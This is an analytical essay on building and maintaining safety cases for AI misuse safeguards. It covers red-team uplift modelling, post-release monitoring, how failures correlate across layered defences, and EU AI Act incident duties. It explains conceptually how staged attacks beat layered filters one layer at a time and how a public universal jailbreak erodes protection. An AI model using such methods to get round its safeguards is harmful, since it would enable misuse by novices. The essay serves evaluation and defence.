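*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a complete case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's chatbot could give real help to a novice trying to cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the chatbot with safeguards adds no more expected harm than a threshold, T.

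Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get answers, in whatever order they like. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. Each red teamer's results form a curve that shows how many requests they got answered after a given time spent trying to get past the safeguards.

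The developer measures account bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. The red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts.

A safety case based on red teaming depends on the red teamers trying hard. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for the risk they reveal and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors should own no shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a release. They should also have at least the information and resources a novice would have.

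An uplift model then converts the red teamers' time into expected harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this once for a world without the chatbot and once for a world with the guarded chatbot. The difference is the uplift:

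U = R_post − R_none.

The two calculations use different success curves, p_none and p_post. (The published formula for R_none uses the curve for the unguarded chatbot instead. This must be a misprint, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

The red-team results enter through p_post. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. Getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days, so

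p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre is the success curve for the unguarded chatbot. In this model, safeguards never stop anyone outright. They slow people down, and some give up before they succeed.

For example, suppose 20 people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Without the chatbot, each person has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. With the unguarded chatbot, the chance after 100 days is 2%, and the expected damage is $400 million. Suppose the chance also grows with the square of the time spent. If the safeguards use up half of the 100 days, each person makes only as much progress as they would in 50 days with the unguarded chatbot. Their chance is then 0.5% and the expected damage is $100 million, an uplift of $80 million over having no chatbot.

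With a threshold of $100 million, the developer could release the chatbot. But if real attackers are quicker than the red team and the safeguards delay them by only 20 days, their chance is 1.28% and the uplift is $236 million.

### Keeping the claim true after release

Many more people can look for jailbreaks after release, so Clymer and colleagues add three policies. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after release and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

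The published example tests whether a month is quick enough by simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak becomes public, after which the guarded chatbot behaves like the unguarded one. The risk doesn't jump at once, because people partway through an attempt still need time to finish. With the example's settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

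The example with 100-day attempts illustrates why a quick response helps. A jailbreak that works for 30 of the 100 days saves the attacker 15 days that the safeguards would have used up. The attacker then makes as much progress as 65 days without safeguards would allow, and the chance of success rises from 0.5% to about 0.85%. If the jailbreak works for all 100 days, the chance is 2%.

### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

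The simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. That seems optimistic. News of a working jailbreak may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and those who had been waiting for one may all start in the same week. If the number of attempts doubles, the risk also doubles and crosses the threshold sooner.

The month for responding also starts only when the developer notices the problem, so the developer has at most two of the three months to notice it. A jailbreak that circulates privately could stay hidden for longer.

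Clymer and colleagues also assume that the chatbot adds risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. Their model leaves out experts who are missing a single step and groups that divide up the work. They compare the red team with individual novices, which is reasonable if most attackers work alone.

The case also requires the safeguards to stay switched on. Clymer and colleagues support this with the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and willing to remove the safeguards. But a setting left Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons off for eleven months on its feedback platforms, with no attacker involved. A developer would do better to check automatically that each safeguard is running wherever the model is in use.

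Finally, much of the evidence is expert judgement. Experts decide whether the harmful requests are representative, how many attempts to expect, how much damage a success would do and whether the uplift model is conservative. Red teaming can't measure any of these. If the estimates of a and D could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimated risk could be wrong by a factor of nine. Developers could choose pessimistic values, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. They call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so its output is weak evidence that the risk is below any particular figure. The model is more useful for finding which inputs would change the decision and therefore deserve more research.

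### Handicaps and planned reassessment

Google DeepMind deals with stronger attackers differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) start from the argument that if the company's own red team can't misuse a model, outsiders can't either. They accept that this is too simple because an outsider may put in much more effort, so they give the red team extra advantages, such as looser filters or full knowledge of the safeguards. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

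By the rule of three, even a long test without a successful attack can't rule out many later ones. Testers can get more evidence from the same number of hours by weakening the defence. If loosening a filter makes attacks ten times easier, 1,000 hours without a successful attack on the loosened filter provide about as much evidence as 10,000 on the real one. But testers have to measure the factor of ten, and it may differ between kinds of attack. Loosening the filter also doesn't help them find attacks that avoid it altogether.

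Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can currently measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model is an attempt to relate the two. Evaluators could give the red team extra advantages and enter its results in the uplift model, which would make the estimate more cautious.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step procedure. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. A developer with excellent test results but no plan for retesting would therefore fail at the last step. The institute also recommends that outsiders gather or review the evidence, which partly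 addresses the concern that developers will judge their own safeguards too leniently.

Reassessment is a lot of work if people have to reread the whole safety case each time something changes. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes partly automating this work with software, using methods from self-driving cars. The software links claims to measurable indicators, so a change in an indicator shows which claims need another look. For a safeguard, an indicator might be the price of a working jailbreak or the number of hours since the red team last found one. This can speed up the response to changes that the indicators track, but a new kind of attack may not affect any of them until it succeeds.

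### The argument that a model adds little

A developer can sometimes make a safety case without relying on safeguards. It can argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm even without them, which Shah and colleagues call an inability case. It can also argue that even if the model is capable, attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument in the dispute over Fable 5, when it showed that other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

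The second argument correctly excludes harm that would happen anyway from uplift, but its conclusion depends on what the developer compares the model with. Suppose expected harm is $20 million a year without any chatbot and $100 million with either or both of two equally helpful ones. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own chatbot would not reduce harm, because attackers would use the other. Withdrawing both would prevent $80 million of harm a year.

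The argument can also stop holding without any change to the model. If the rival chatbot gets better safeguards, attackers lose their alternative, and the uplift from the first chatbot rises from nothing to $80 million. A comparison with a downloadable rival stays valid longer, because the rival's developer can't recall the copies.

A new model can invalidate this argument immediately, because developers usually release a model when it can do things that others can't, and some of those things may be dangerous. Better software for running an old model, or better prompting, can also give it abilities that the original comparison missed. A safety case that relies on this argument should therefore list the other tools, give the date of the comparison, and specify what would require a new comparison.

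### Whether layers multiply

Developers often protect a model with several safeguards and argue that an attack has to get past all of them. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks, the two together let through 1%, provided that they fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that face the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two failure rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both layers fail 5.5% of the time. With a correlation of 1, the second layer adds nothing.

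They tested how layers combine in practice by putting seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model, and attacking it with 100 harmful requests in each of three runs. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, provided nearly all the protection. The table excludes it and shows the share of requests on which attacks succeeded against the other six.

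| Six layers | Requests on which attacks succeed |
|---|---|
| Prediction from multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Prediction from counting requests on which every layer failed separately | 47% |
| Measured result for all six together | 57% |
| Measured result for the best single layer | 65% |

The second prediction was too optimistic, even though it accounts for requests that defeat every layer. Six layers together beat the best single layer, but by much less than either prediction implied. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger layer alone.

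Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for 71% of the average correlation between the failures of any two of the six layers. The fact that layers failed together therefore doesn't necessarily mean they worked in similar ways. No pair failed together clearly more often than two separate runs of the same attack succeeded together on the model with no safeguards.

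Attacks succeeded on 2% of requests when the classifying model was included and on 3% against that model alone, a difference too small to mean much. A second kind of attack got past the classifying model on 19% of requests with only a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have written a safety case that understated the classifying model's failure rate by a factor of about six.

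Combining the layers also blocked more harmless requests than expected. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless requests were refused by at least one layer, but the assembled system refused 83%. These requests were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so the figures would be lower for ordinary users. Vicuna-7B is old and most of the layers were weak, so the success rates are poor evidence about commercial products. The gap between the predicted and measured results is more likely to carry over, because the same kind of error appeared on a second model.

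Independent layers of defence aren't enough when attackers can work on one layer at a time. If each of two layers takes about 100 tries to beat, an attacker who has to beat both by luck in the same attempt needs about 10,000 tries, while one who can solve them separately and combine the solutions needs about 200. With three layers, the figures are about a million and 300. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested a layered defence on a set of clearly harmful requests. Standard attacks never succeeded, but a staged attack succeeded on 71% of the requests.

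A safety case can claim very little from separate scores for each of the system's layers of defense. The developer has to test the whole system against attackers who know it has layers and who get as much feedback as real users would.

### Is a temporary claim enough for a catastrophe?

Nobody can show that a safeguard will resist every future attack, so a claim that covers only the next month and is renewed as evidence comes in is easier to defend than a permanent one. Clymer and colleagues think this approach can work for misuse that takes novices weeks or months, because the developer can notice a jailbreak and respond before most attempts succeed.

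The objection to making safety claims one month at a time is that developers may learn a claim was wrong through a disaster. Shah and colleagues argue that severe harms need a different approach from most other harms, because a developer can't wait to see them happen before deciding what to do. McKenzie and colleagues argue that red teaming for a limited time could greatly overestimate how secure a system is. If so, even the first month's claim would be unreliable.

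The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Clymer and colleagues admit that their case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to do great harm, and they leave such threats to future work. The deciding factor is whether noticing and responding takes less time than an attacker needs.

Even where the timing works, the risk from renewed claims adds up. If each monthly claim has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one is badly wrong over three years is about 30%. A developer should therefore set a limit on the risk over the model's whole deployment, as well as for each month.

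Temporary claims also depend on the developer being willing to restrict a popular product based on an estimate. The White House and Anthropic disagreed within days about whether the Fable 5 bypass was serious, and a company with paying customers has a reason to resolve such doubts in its own favour. These claims would be more credible if the developer published the threshold for restricting the product in advance or let an outsider decide when the estimate had crossed it.

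For harms that a single answer could unlock, a monitored claim about general release seems too weak on its own. The developer could give the model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also mentions strengthening likely targets, for example by protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. That would reduce the damage even if the safeguards failed.

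### Release conditions in practice

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

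The pause is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which Ortutay (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

The pause resembles Clymer and colleagues' first policy, under which a model stays unreleased until its safeguards are good enough. The pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost when its safeguards fall short. It is much weaker evidence that the safeguards will be adequate when the pause ends, because Anthropic decides when to end it. Outsiders could judge that decision only if they knew the standard and saw the test results.

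*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would leave less of this to developers, including requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. As Ortutay reports, the government or licensed organisations would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. The law could also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic has already brought in outside evaluators with employee-like access, including the testing organisations METR and SecureBio.

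### What European law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with such models. A code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers don't have to sign it and may show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

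The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code treats risk assessment as continuous. Signatories carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market. Afterwards they have to monitor the model in use, take account of serious incidents and run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a set time or when more users get access. If the results are concerning, they have to investigate further or repeat the full assessment.

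Much of this matches what Clymer and colleagues propose, but signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They have to describe and justify those criteria, so regulators can challenge them. Still, two developers could follow the same procedure and accept different amounts of risk.

A developer's promise to keep testing is more credible when a regulator can ask for the results. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

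Developers also have to report serious incidents. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The full report has to cover any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, but the first report can leave this out. That is sensible, since a developer may need weeks to work out what happened, but it means other developers with the same weakness can't count on these reports for an early warning.

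The reporting duty may miss some important events. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The list of a report's contents includes near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and nobody uses it to do harm, the developer may not have to file an incident report, even though the discovery could defeat the model's safety case. The duty to keep monitoring might still lead the developer to reassess the model, if the researcher tells the developer about the jailbreak.
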